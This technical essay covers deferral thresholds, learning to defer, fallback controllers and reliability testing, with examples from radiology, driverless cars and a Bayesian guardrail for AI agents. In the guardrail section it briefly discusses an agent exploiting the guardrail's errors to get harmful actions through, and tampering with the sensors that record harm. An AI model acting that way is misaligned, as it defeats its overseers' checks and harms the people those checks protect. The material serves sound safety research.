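Cutting the number of scans by 70% reduces the work by less than 70%, because the remaining scans take longer to read. In PRAIM, the average reading time was 39 seconds for examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds for the others. Removing those tagged as normal would have cut the number of examinations in the group with software by 59%, but the reading time by only about 46%.

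Deferral also changes the mix of scans the radiologist reads. At the invented hospital, the share that are abnormal rises from 15% to 49%. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* suggests that spending most of the day on normal scans may make radiologists more likely to miss an abnormality, in which case removing those scans should improve vigilance. Nash and colleagues argue instead that a list of difficult cases is more tiring, and that radiologists who rarely see normal scans may lose their sense of what normal looks like. Both arguments are plausible, but neither source measures the effect.

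Radiologists who receive only deferred scans also know that the classifier was not confident, even if nobody tells them. If half of these scans are abnormal, radiologists can reasonably call more of them abnormal. They will then miss fewer abnormal scans but raise more false alarms, so the hospital should measure the two kinds of error separately. PRAIM does not show how strong this effect is. Radiologists took a median of 30 seconds to read examinations without a verdict and 16 seconds to read those tagged as normal, but the examinations without a verdict were also harder, and the researchers could not measure reading times in the control group.

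Nash and colleagues suggest mixing some cleared scans back into the list. If the hospital adds 1,000 randomly chosen cleared scans to the 3,000 deferred ones, the share of abnormal scans falls to about 37%, and the radiologist can no longer be sure that the classifier deferred a given scan. The added scans also serve as the random audit that the hospital needs to detect a shift, but the radiologist has to read a third more scans.

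In PRAIM, the software showed a warning about a highly suspicious examination only after the radiologist had judged it normal, so that the warning would not influence the first judgement. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. A hospital can do the same for deferred cases by showing the classifier's output only after the radiologist has made a first judgement.

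The fallback must also have enough capacity for when the classifier stops working. In GEMINI, a software fault kept the images of 4,992 women (29%) from reaching the AI. This did no harm because people were reading every examination anyway. But if the classifier failed at a hospital that had cut its staff to handle 3,000 of its 10,000 scans, the remaining staff would have to read all 10,000.

### Learning to defer

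Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to deferral. If the fallback makes mistakes, the penalty varies from case to case, and a confidence threshold can defer the wrong cases even when the scores are perfectly calibrated.

| | Classifier's chance of being right | Radiologist's chance of being right | Threshold of 0.96 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A | 95% | 90% | defer | accept |
| Scan B | 97% | 99.5% | accept | defer |

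The threshold leads to 0.13 errors on average over the two scans, and the better choice leads to 0.055. Learning-to-defer methods train the deferral rule to account for the expert's errors. Mao's *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes an argument by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri that a confidence threshold is generally suboptimal, even when the penalty for deferring is fixed, unless the classifier is the best possible one.

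The methods try to minimise a deferral loss. When the system accepts a case, the loss is 1 if its output is wrong and 0 if it is right. When it defers, the loss is *c*, which is usually 1 if the expert is wrong and 0 if the expert is right, perhaps plus a fee for the expert's time. Training therefore requires cases with both the true answer and the expert's answer.

This loss jumps between values, so ordinary training can't minimise it directly. Mozannar and Sontag proposed a common solution in 2020: give the network an extra output for "defer" and minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. If *p*<sub>y</sub> is the softmax score of the true answer and *p*<sub>defer</sub> that of the extra output, the surrogate is

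$$-\log p_y - (1-c)\log p_{\text{defer}}.$$

If the radiologist read a training scan correctly, *c* is 0 and the network can reduce its loss by raising the score for either the true answer or "defer". If the radiologist was wrong, *c* is 1 and only raising the score for the true answer reduces the loss. So the network learns to defer the kinds of scan that it doesn't read well but radiologists do.

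#### What the consistency theorems promise

A surrogate is useful only if minimising it also minimises the deferral loss. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) study three versions of this property and construct surrogates that have them when there are several experts.

- Bayes-consistency means that if the surrogate loss approaches the lowest value any rule could achieve, the deferral loss does too.
- Realizable *H*-consistency concerns the set *H* of rules that the chosen type of network can represent. If some rule in *H* has zero deferral loss, then any rule in *H* that minimises the surrogate also has zero deferral loss.
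- An *H*-consistency bound holds before the limit. It bounds the gap between a rule's deferral loss and the best in *H* by a function of the same gap for the surrogate, with a correction for how well *H* can fit individual inputs.

None of these theorems limits the error of a deployed system, because they all compare a rule with the best one available. If the best rule in *H* has a system error of 5%, a consistent method may produce a rule with the same error. The theorems also refer to true average losses, which nobody knows, and they don't guarantee that training on a finite sample gets close to the minimum. If the function in an *H*-consistency bound is a square root, even a surrogate gap of 0.0001 allows one percentage point of additional deferral loss.

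The hospital can combine learning to defer, which can give a better ordering of the cases, with a calibrated threshold. It can use the amount by which the network's score for "normal" exceeds its score for "defer" as the confidence score, and set a threshold on this with a calibration sample. The binomial bounds hold for any confidence score, so the sample still provides the guarantee.

#### Experts who change

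These methods usually assume a fixed expert, but a radiologist gets tired, goes home or is replaced. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a deferral rule that keeps learning as the available experts and their reliability change. The only feedback after each case is whether the chosen action was right. The paper bounds the method's regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best fixed rule of the same type in hindsight. Over *T* cases, the regret grows at most in proportion to *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, so the average excess loss per case tends to zero.

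The bound on the method's excess loss per case falls slowly. With two classes, one expert and the two size limits in the bound set to 1, the bound on total excess loss over *T* cases is about 6.2 × *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, ignoring an unspecified constant. That allows an excess loss of 0.29 per case after 10,000 cases and 0.06 after a million. The method must also sometimes choose an action at random to learn, which for a hospital could mean clearing a scan that the rule would have deferred. It also requires the true answer for cleared scans, which the hospital normally doesn't have.

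### Automatic fallbacks and the time to switch

A vehicle often can't wait for a person to handle a deferred case, so it needs an automatic fallback. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues measured how much deferral reduces the errors of several classifiers. On data about attacks on computer networks, checks on the inputs and scores reduced one classifier's errors from 12.3% of all cases to 2.3%. The checks deferred 24.5% of cases, but only 41% of these would have been errors, so about 14 in every 100 inputs would have triggered a fallback unnecessarily.

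Zoppi and colleagues note that deferring helps a vehicle only if there is still time for emergency braking or evasive steering. The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, builds this condition into the system. It pairs a complex controller, which may include learned components, with a simple controller that engineers can verify:

1. Engineers calculate the recoverable region, which contains every state from which the simple controller can keep the vehicle safe. Reachability analysis is one way to do this.
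2. While the complex controller is driving, a monitor repeatedly checks whether any command it might give could take the vehicle out of this region before the simple controller can take over.
3. If so, the simple controller takes over immediately.

#### A car and an obstacle

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The simple controller brakes at 6 m/s², and it takes half a second from the decision to switch until the brakes work. If *v* is the speed, τ the delay and *b* the braking rate, the car needs a distance of

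$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 \text{ metres}.$$

Suppose the camera's confidence drops below the threshold when the car is 40 metres from an obstacle. The system defers, as it should, but the car travels 10 metres before it starts to brake and hits the obstacle at 23 km/h. The selective error could still be zero, because the system never accepted a wrong output.

Even 43.3 metres is too little if the complex controller could issue an unsafe command during the delay. If it accelerates at 3 m/s² for that half-second, the car needs 48.9 metres to stop. The guarantee must therefore require the system to have either recognised an obstacle or switched controllers by the time the car is 48.9 metres away from it. Engineers can test this statistically by counting a run as bad if the system misses that deadline even once.

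A human fallback needs an earlier deadline. If the driver takes 5 seconds to look up and start braking, the car covers 100 metres in that time and needs another 33 to stop. If the driver doesn't react, the automatic brake must still take over by 48.9 metres.

The safety proof for Simplex doesn't depend on the confidence score, so it holds even if the learned component gives a wrong output with high confidence, provided the monitor has the vehicle's true state. A confidence threshold can make the system switch earlier, but it can't replace the check on the state. That check also needs its own source of information, because a monitor that measures the distance to an obstacle with the same camera and network that failed to detect it won't switch in time. A separate radar would help, with its measurement error added to the required distance.

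### When stopping is dangerous

The car's fallback is to brake, and braking carries its own risk. Suppose one emergency stop in 1,000 on a busy road causes a rear-end collision.

| Per million kilometres | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions from wrong outputs that the system accepts | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Emergency stops | 100 | 1,000 |
| Collisions caused by those stops | 0.1 | 1.0 |
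| All collisions | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The higher threshold prevents more than half of the collisions due to wrong outputs, but it makes the car less safe overall. The best threshold depends on how hazardous the fallback is, which a bound on selective error does not measure.

A safe stop is not always possible. Zoppi and colleagues contrast railways, where a component that repeatedly gives no output can trigger a safe stop, with aerospace, where the system has to tolerate the missing output and keep operating.

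The taxiing aircraft from the previous section can face this problem. It can stop safely on an empty taxiway, but not while crossing a runway where another aircraft is about to land. If the runway is 60 metres wide and the aircraft is 40 metres long, crossing at 5 metres per second takes 20 seconds, or 200 frames at ten per second. If the system defers each frame independently with probability 0.1%, and the aircraft stops at every deferral, it will stop on the runway in 18% of crossings.

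The runway therefore needs a different fallback, such as continuing straight ahead using sensors that don't depend on the camera. The system must check that this fallback is available before the aircraft enters the runway, while it can still stop safely.

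## Failures too rare to measure by testing

With 299 error-free scans, the hospital can show that at most 1% of its cleared scans are errors. A 1% failure rate would be too high for the brake that takes over when a car's camera system has low confidence. Engineers may want such a fallback to fail at most once in 10,000 uses, or once in a billion hours, and halving the allowed failure rate roughly doubles the testing needed.

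### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, engineers need enough failure-free trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

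The approximation works because ln 20 is almost exactly 3 and −ln(1 − *p*) is almost *p* when *p* is small. This "rule of three" is the Clopper-Pearson bound when there are no errors.

To show an error rate below 1 in 10,000, the hospital needs about 30,000 cleared scans without an error. If the classifier clears 70% of scans, that takes a calibration sample of about 43,000. A single error raises the requirement to about 47,000 cleared scans. To have a good chance of passing, the classifier's true error rate must also be well below the target. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, the classifier has only a 22% chance of clearing 30,000 scans without an error. For a 90% chance, the true rate must be about 1/28 of the target.

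For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the rule gives 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running day and night would take 34 years, and the software would have to stay unchanged for all of that time.

### The arguments of 1993

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied this reasoning to ordinary flight software. For a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, they calculated that testing one copy until it failed would take 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

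Developers can try to shorten the test by recording how the failure rate falls as they fix each bug, then extrapolating the trend. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But developers find a bug by waiting for it to cause a failure, and the wait for the 23rd alone would be about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

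Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely and are quick to test. If a system acts once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. An X-ray classifier is closer to this case than a flight controller, because it can score an archive of scans quickly. However, someone also has to determine the right answer for each scan, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking answers often takes longer than running the program.

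Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the state of the art, and that the harder part is usually demonstrating that a product meets them. A Bayesian calculation shows why. Suppose every failure rate over a wide range seems equally likely before testing. After *T* hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is *T*/(*T* + *t*). A system that has run for 10,000 hours without failing has an even chance of surviving the next 10,000. Its chance of surviving another billion is about 1 in 100,000, and any stronger claim must rest on evidence other than the test.

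### From 1.3 million to 271 million driverless miles

Self-driving cars made this problem familiar outside aviation. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimated that developers would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. This would have taken the fleets of the time tens or hundreds of years. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock saying that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. The same article gives 32,028 deaths in about 3 trillion miles of American driving, or roughly 1.07 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 280 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is lower.

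Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas, has now almost reached that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
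|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 440 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 180 | about 1,020 | 82% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. With 3 serious crashes, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate of 0.21. The analysis is Waymo's own, but it uses published crash reports and peer-reviewed methods, so others can check it. One weakness is that Waymo identifies serious injuries from police reports and counts a crash as "unknown" if it could not obtain the report.

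Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths. At the average American death rate, 271.3 million miles would produce 2.9 deaths, so even zero deaths would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that the cars' rate is lower. The average is also only a rough comparison, because it includes motorways and country roads. If the cars were only 20% less likely than humans to be in a fatal crash, a fleet would need to drive about 13 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the difference.

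The figures also combine many software releases. If the current release has driven 20 million miles without a serious crash, the upper bound on its serious-crash rate is 0.15 per million miles, only slightly below the human rate. The comparison covers surface streets in cities with little snow, so it provides no evidence about motorways or blizzards. It also hides differences between types of crash. Injuries in rear-end crashes were only 48% less frequent than for human drivers.

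Finally, the data cover whole vehicles, with all their sensors and remote assistance, so they do not show how often the perception network is wrong when its confidence is above the threshold.

### Multiplying the failure rates of redundant channels

Engineers often hope to reach a very low failure rate by combining two systems that each have a moderate one. Suppose a car's camera and radar each miss 1 obstacle in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same obstacle once in 100 million encounters. Testing the two sensors separately takes tens of thousands of encounters, while testing the combined rate directly would take 300 million.

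If both sensors miss with probability *p* and their misses have correlation ρ, the probability that both miss is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

The first term is tiny, so even a very small correlation dominates the result.

| Correlation between misses | Both sensors miss | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 50 million | 2 times |
| 0.001 | 1 in 9 million | 11 times |
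| 0.01 | 1 in 990,000 | 101 times |

Bad weather alone can produce such a correlation. Suppose 1% of encounters happen in heavy rain, and each sensor misses 0.5% of obstacles in heavy rain and 0.005% in other weather. Suppose also that the sensors' misses are independent within each kind of weather. Each sensor's overall miss rate is still about 1 in 10,000, but both sensors miss the same obstacle about once in 4 million encounters, which is 25 times the product of their overall rates.

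Butler and Finelli make the same point about software. In their example, three separately written programs vote on each output, each program fails once in a million runs, and there is one run per second. If the programs fail independently, the chance of a system failure is about 1 in 100 million per hour. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour.

Ordinary testing can't show whether channels fail independently when failures are this rare. If two channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, independence predicts a joint failure once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli suppose that the real figure is once in 10 million hours, a thousand times the predicted rate. A 100-year test would most likely show no joint failure, and engineers might take this as evidence of independence.

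Experiments at failure rates high enough to measure have found that different versions of a program do not fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe a study by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. Redundancy is still worthwhile, because Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, cite clear evidence that using different versions gives some gain over using a single one. But without evidence about joint failures, the only safe claim is that the pair fails no more often than its better member, which for the car means at most 1 in 10,000.

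### Simulation and the error of the simulator

A simulator can run millions of encounters overnight. It can also concentrate on dangerous ones, a technique called importance sampling. If *P*(*x*) is the frequency of situation *x* on the road and *Q*(*x*) its frequency in the simulation, the estimated crash rate over *N* runs is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,\mathrm{crash}(x_i),$$

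where crash(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is 1 if run *i* ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The fraction plays the same role as the density ratio that corrects a calibration sample for a new mix of patients.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in heavy rain in 1 encounter out of 100,000, the car hits 1% of these pedestrians, and it has no other crashes. The overall crash rate is then 1 in 10 million. Ordinary simulation needs a billion runs to produce 100 crashes and estimate this rate to within about 10%. If half the simulated encounters are the dangerous kind, 20,000 runs are enough.

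More runs reduce only the sampling error. If real rain impairs the camera more than simulated rain does, and the car hits 3% of these pedestrians, the true rate is three times the estimate. If such encounters are five times as common as the engineers think, the estimate is too low by another factor of five. Situations that the simulator can't produce contribute nothing to the estimate, however dangerous they are.

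If a share *d* of all encounters would end in a crash but appear safe in the simulator, the true crash rate can exceed the simulated rate by *d*. To support a claim of 1 in 10 million, engineers need to know that *d* is below 1 in 10 million. By the rule of three, checking this by comparing simulated and real outcomes would take 30 million randomly chosen encounters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that enough testing of a complete system may be feasible if engineers have high confidence in the simulation's realism, but notes that the variety of environments makes this harder for cars.

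Waymo has used simulation to study deaths, which its road data can't yet address. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the ways people crash, but it can't reveal crashes that only the software would cause.

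### Precursor events

Near misses and hard braking are much more common than crashes. Measuring these precursors instead reduces the testing needed only if engineers take the ratio of crashes to precursors from another source, such as an earlier version of the car, and assume that it still holds. Suppose a car brakes hard once every 10,000 miles, and 3,000 of these events pass without a crash. By the rule of three, at most 1 in 1,000 such events leads to a crash, with 95% confidence, which gives at most one such crash per 10 million miles. But collecting 3,000 events takes 30 million miles of driving, and 30 million miles without a crash give the same bound directly.

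That assumption can easily fail. A common precursor in road testing is a disengagement, in which control passes from the car to a human driver. A developer could halve the number of disengagements by lowering the confidence threshold, but the car would then act on more of its wrong outputs. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that the trend in disengagements helps with planning tests but is not a suitable basis for safety claims.

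### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, for example that a simple emergency brake has passed formal verification. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior, a probability for every possible failure rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that inventing one adds assumptions nobody can justify, and that these can determine the result when the test contains few or no failures.

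Conservative Bayesian inference requires engineers to state only the part of the prior they can defend. Among the priors that fit this statement, it then finds the one that gives the worst result. For example, engineers who want to show that a brake fails in at most 1 of 10,000 uses might state only that they are 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000.

If the test shows no failures, the worst prior puts all of the probability at two points. It places the favourable 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000, the highest rate the statement allows. The other 10% goes just above 1 in 10,000, where the brake misses the target but has the best chance of surviving the test undetected. With θ for the prior confidence, ε for the rate of 1 in 100,000 and *p* for the target, the confidence after *n* uses without a failure is at least

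$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

After 8,300 uses, the two terms in the denominator are 0.828 and 0.044, so the confidence is 95%. The rule of three would require 30,000 uses. The size of this reduction depends heavily on the prior.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Failure-free uses needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 10,000 |
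|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | none |

With a prior confidence of 50%, the Bayesian method requires more testing than the rule of three. The requirements can differ because the rule of three limits the chance that a bad brake would pass the test, while the Bayesian confidence is the probability that the brake being tested is good.

Seeing a failure changes which prior is worst. Suppose the engineers add the assumption that every brake of this type fails at least once in 10 million uses on average, and they see one failure in 8,300 uses. The worst prior now puts the favourable 90% at 1 in 10 million, where a failure is least likely, and the confidence drops to 2%. That is very harsh, since the engineers might find a rate of 1 in 100,000 just as plausible. A more detailed prior would help, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections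 of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the prior becomes fully specified.

The method's weak point is the source of the 90% prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the share of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that proved free of safety faults. There may be no such record for a new kind of neural network, so they are more hopeful about simple safety subsystems. The most extreme targets also remain impractical to demonstrate. Even with 90% prior confidence in a rate of one failure per 10 billion hours, showing a rate of one per billion would take about 830 million hours, or 95,000 years.

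### Rejecting actions when the true risk is unknown

Conservative Bayesian inference bounds the failure rate of a whole system. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar caution to individual actions. It describes a guardrail, a program that blocks an AI system's proposed action if the risk of harm could be above a threshold. The guardrail considers many theories of how the world works, one of which is true, though nobody knows which. Each theory predicts how likely the action is to cause harm, and each has a posterior probability, which is its probability given the data so far.

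| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 8% | 5% |
| C | 2% | 60% |

The average risk in this invented example is 1.7%, so a guardrail that compared the average with a 2% threshold would allow the action. If theory B or C is true, the real risk is far higher.

The main result replaces the average with the highest risk among the plausible theories. A theory is plausible if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. With α at 5%, theories A and B qualify and the bound is 5%. With α at 1%, theory C also qualifies and the bound rises to 60%. Both bounds block the action.

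Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk stays within the bound for every action at every time. The data need not be independent. The proof resembles the argument that limits false alarms in a betting monitor. Under the true theory, one divided by its posterior probability does not increase on average. The chance that the posterior ever falls below δ times the prior is therefore at most δ, and the true theory counts as plausible as long as its posterior stays above that level.

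They also prove a simpler result for independent data from one distribution. The guardrail uses the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted risk, which is theory C in the table. With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable, though the theorem doesn't specify how much data is needed. The chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's, so it must then predict at least as much risk, and its prediction is an upper bound on the true risk.

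#### The exploding slot machine

In the experiment, an agent chose among ten levers for up to 25 turns. Each lever had ten binary features, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features earned a reward. The machine exploded if a single reward was too high, so seeking higher rewards conflicted with safety. There were 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start, so the guardrail could calculate every posterior probability exactly.

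Over 10,000 episodes, the guardrail rejected few actions when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. As α approached 0, it rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely exploded but received little reward. Intermediate values did about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk. The theorem gives 95% confidence only if α is below 0.05/1,024, or about 1 in 20,000, which is low enough to make the guardrail overcautious.

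Even a guardrail that used the true risk of every action allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per action. Bengio and colleagues calculate that 25 actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. The risk from each action accumulates over a run, as does the risk of a perception error in each frame.

#### Obstacles to using the bound at scale

The theorem assumes that the true theory is on the list and that its prior probability is known well enough to choose α. A realistic theory of the world would be very complex. If its prior probability were one in 2<sup>100</sup>, α would have to be below about 4 × 10<sup>−32</sup> for 95% confidence. The plausible theories would then almost certainly include one that predicts disaster from any action. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. They also have no efficient way to calculate the posterior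 probabilities, or to find the most cautious plausible theory before the system has to act.

A neural network would have to approximate both, and the theorem doesn't cover its errors. An agent that learned to exploit those errors could get harmful actions past the guardrail. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) addresses part of this problem. It bounds the probability that training produces a predictor whose use raises the odds of harm by more than a set limit, even with a guardrail.

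Harm is also hard to define. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the sensors record it. Their predictions match until the sensors fail to record harm correctly, so earlier data cannot show which theory is right. A small enough α keeps both on the list of plausible theories. The guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper with the sensors, if tampering counts as harm under the true theory.

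## How a threshold guarantee enters a safety case

Before the X-ray classifier may clear scans in a clinic, someone has to decide that the clinic will be safe enough with it. A bound of 0.77% on its selective error is only part of what they need to know. In many industries, the operator sets out the full reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British regulators require one for nuclear power.

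*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses a common notation that builds a safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. An argument explains why evidence or smaller claims are enough to support a larger claim. Anything else the argument relies on becomes a side-claim and needs its own support.

### From a hazard to a 1% target

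"Acceptably safe" is too vague to test, so the clinic has to replace it with testable requirements. Dong and colleagues start with a hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry. For each flow of information in the system, a team uses guide words such as "no", "wrong" and "too late" to identify possible faults, then asks what could cause each fault and what harm could follow. For X-ray reports, "wrong" includes a normal report on an abnormal scan, and "no" includes a report that never reaches the doctor.

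A fault tree then connects these causes to the harm. Suppose the clinic will accept at most 20 harmful delays in treatment per 10,000 patients, and estimates that one missed abnormality in ten leads to such a delay. It can then permit 200 misses. Any one cause is enough for a miss, so the clinic can divide the 200 misses among the causes.

| Cause of a missed abnormality | Misses permitted per 10,000 patients |
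|---|---|
| A radiologist misses it on a deferred scan | 120 |
| A report gets lost or goes to the wrong doctor | 10 |
| The classifier clears the scan | 70 |

At 70% acceptance, 70 misses are 1% of the cleared scans, which is the hospital's target. But this target is very sensitive to the estimate that one in ten misses leads to a harmful delay. If 15% do, the clinic can permit only 133 misses. The first two causes account for 130, which leaves 3 for the classifier, or a selective error of 0.05%. The invented classifier doesn't reach that even at its strictest threshold.

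The limit of 20 harmful delays also needs a justification. Dong and colleagues list several principles that regulators use. British law requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means weighing further reductions against their cost. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and American regulators ask whether a new medical device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The choice of principle can determine whether a classifier is acceptable. In the earlier example, radiologists made 20 errors on the 7,000 scans that the classifier now clears. Under the French principle, the classifier could make at most 20 errors on those scans, a rate of 0.29%, so its true rate of 0.6% would be too high.

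Targets are much stricter when the harm is death. Dietterich gives the example of a self-driving lorry on a motorway, with an acceptable risk of death of 1 in 100 million hours when another vehicle cuts in. Suppose a vehicle cuts in once every ten hours and every resulting crash is fatal. To meet the target, the lorry can crash in at most 1 in 10 million cut-ins. If an emergency brake fails in 1 in 10,000 cases where the camera misses the vehicle, the camera can miss at most 1 vehicle in 1,000. Engineers must measure the brake's failure rate in the conditions that defeat the camera, because the two failures may be correlated.

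### A safety case for the X-ray system

The table below sets out a short safety case for the clinic. A "proved" claim follows mathematically, a "measured" claim rests on data, an "assumed" claim is one that nobody has fully tested, and a "judged" claim rests on the opinion of the people responsible.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The system is acceptably safe for adult outpatients at this clinic | judged |
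| At most 20 harmful delays per 10,000 patients is acceptable | judged |
| The hazard analysis found every important cause of harmful delay | judged |
| One missed abnormality in ten leads to a harmful delay | measured on old cases, assumed for new ones |
| Radiologists and lost reports together cause at most 130 misses per 10,000 patients | measured |
| The system clears at most 70% of scans | measured |
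| At most 1% of cleared scans are abnormal | assumed, because some of its support is |
| For independent scans with correct labels, the binomial bound is valid for at least 95% of samples | proved |
| In the sample, 3 of 1,000 cleared scans were abnormal, which gives a bound of 0.77% | measured |
| The sample consists of independent draws from the patients the clinic will see | assumed |
| The labels in the sample are correct | judged by a panel |
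| The installed software is the version that the clinic calibrated | measured, by comparing the files |

Only one claim in the table is proved, and it probably needed attention least. A sharper theorem could lower the bound, but it would not help establish the claims about future patients, labels or hazards.

Suppose the hazard analysis overlooked that some doctors treat a normal X-ray report as proof that the patient has no cancer. In every 10,000 patients, these doctors cancel further tests for 14 whose cancer doesn't show on an X-ray, and all 14 suffer a harmful delay. The classifier's allowance of 70 misses accounts for only 7 harmful delays. Even if the classifier never made an error, the clinic could have up to 27 harmful delays, above its limit of 20, and the theorem and the measured bound would still be correct.

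The clinic can check some of the assumptions later by auditing cleared scans, and it can record in the safety case what result would make it stop using the classifier. Dong and colleagues recommend this kind of "dynamic" safety case, in which operators keep updating the main estimates from data collected in use.

### A reliability estimate built from small cells

Dong and colleagues also propose a method for estimating how often a classifier is wrong. They want to use two kinds of information that ordinary testing ignores: how often each kind of input occurs in use, and how the classifier behaves close to known examples. They divide the space of possible inputs into *m* small cells and calculate

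$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i,$$

where Op<sub>i</sub> is the share of future inputs that fall in cell *i*, λ<sub>i</sub> is the error rate in that cell, and λ is the overall error rate. Their main example is a classifier that sorts points in a square into two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights.

1. They find the shortest distance between two data points with different labels, which is 0.004013, and make the cells slightly smaller. This gives 250 × 250 cells, and they assume that all points in a cell have the same true label.
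2. They estimate from the collected data how often future points will fall in each cell.
3. They test the classifier on random points in each cell. If the cell contains data, they use the label of that data. If it is empty, they use the label that the classifier itself gives most often there. If the data in the cell have conflicting labels, they count the whole cell as wrong.
4. They combine the results with the formula and calculate an upper confidence bound.

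To use this method for a confidence threshold, one would count only errors that score above the threshold, and λ would then be the joint error.

The next table gives the results for the main example and two other artificial datasets. The last column is recalculated from the published means and variances.

| Dataset | Error on test points | Estimated λ | Published 97.5% bound | Recalculated bound |
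|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% | about 0.9% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% | about 1.6% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% | about 0.8% |

The published bounds appear to contain a mistake. The formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the mean, but the published figures match the mean plus 1.96 times the variance. They are correct only if the column labelled "variance" contains standard deviations. Otherwise, the correct bounds are 1.5 to 2 times the published ones.

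A bigger concern is that the method's estimates are lower than the test errors. If the test points are typical of future inputs, the test error is a direct estimate of λ, and for the sparse dataset it is almost ten times the method's estimate. Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the classifier's robustness, but the rule for empty cells is another likely cause. If the classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, the majority vote adopts its wrong label, and the method records no errors there. Sparse data leave more cells empty, which would explain why the gap is largest for that dataset. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a strong assumption if the classifier does very badly in some regions.

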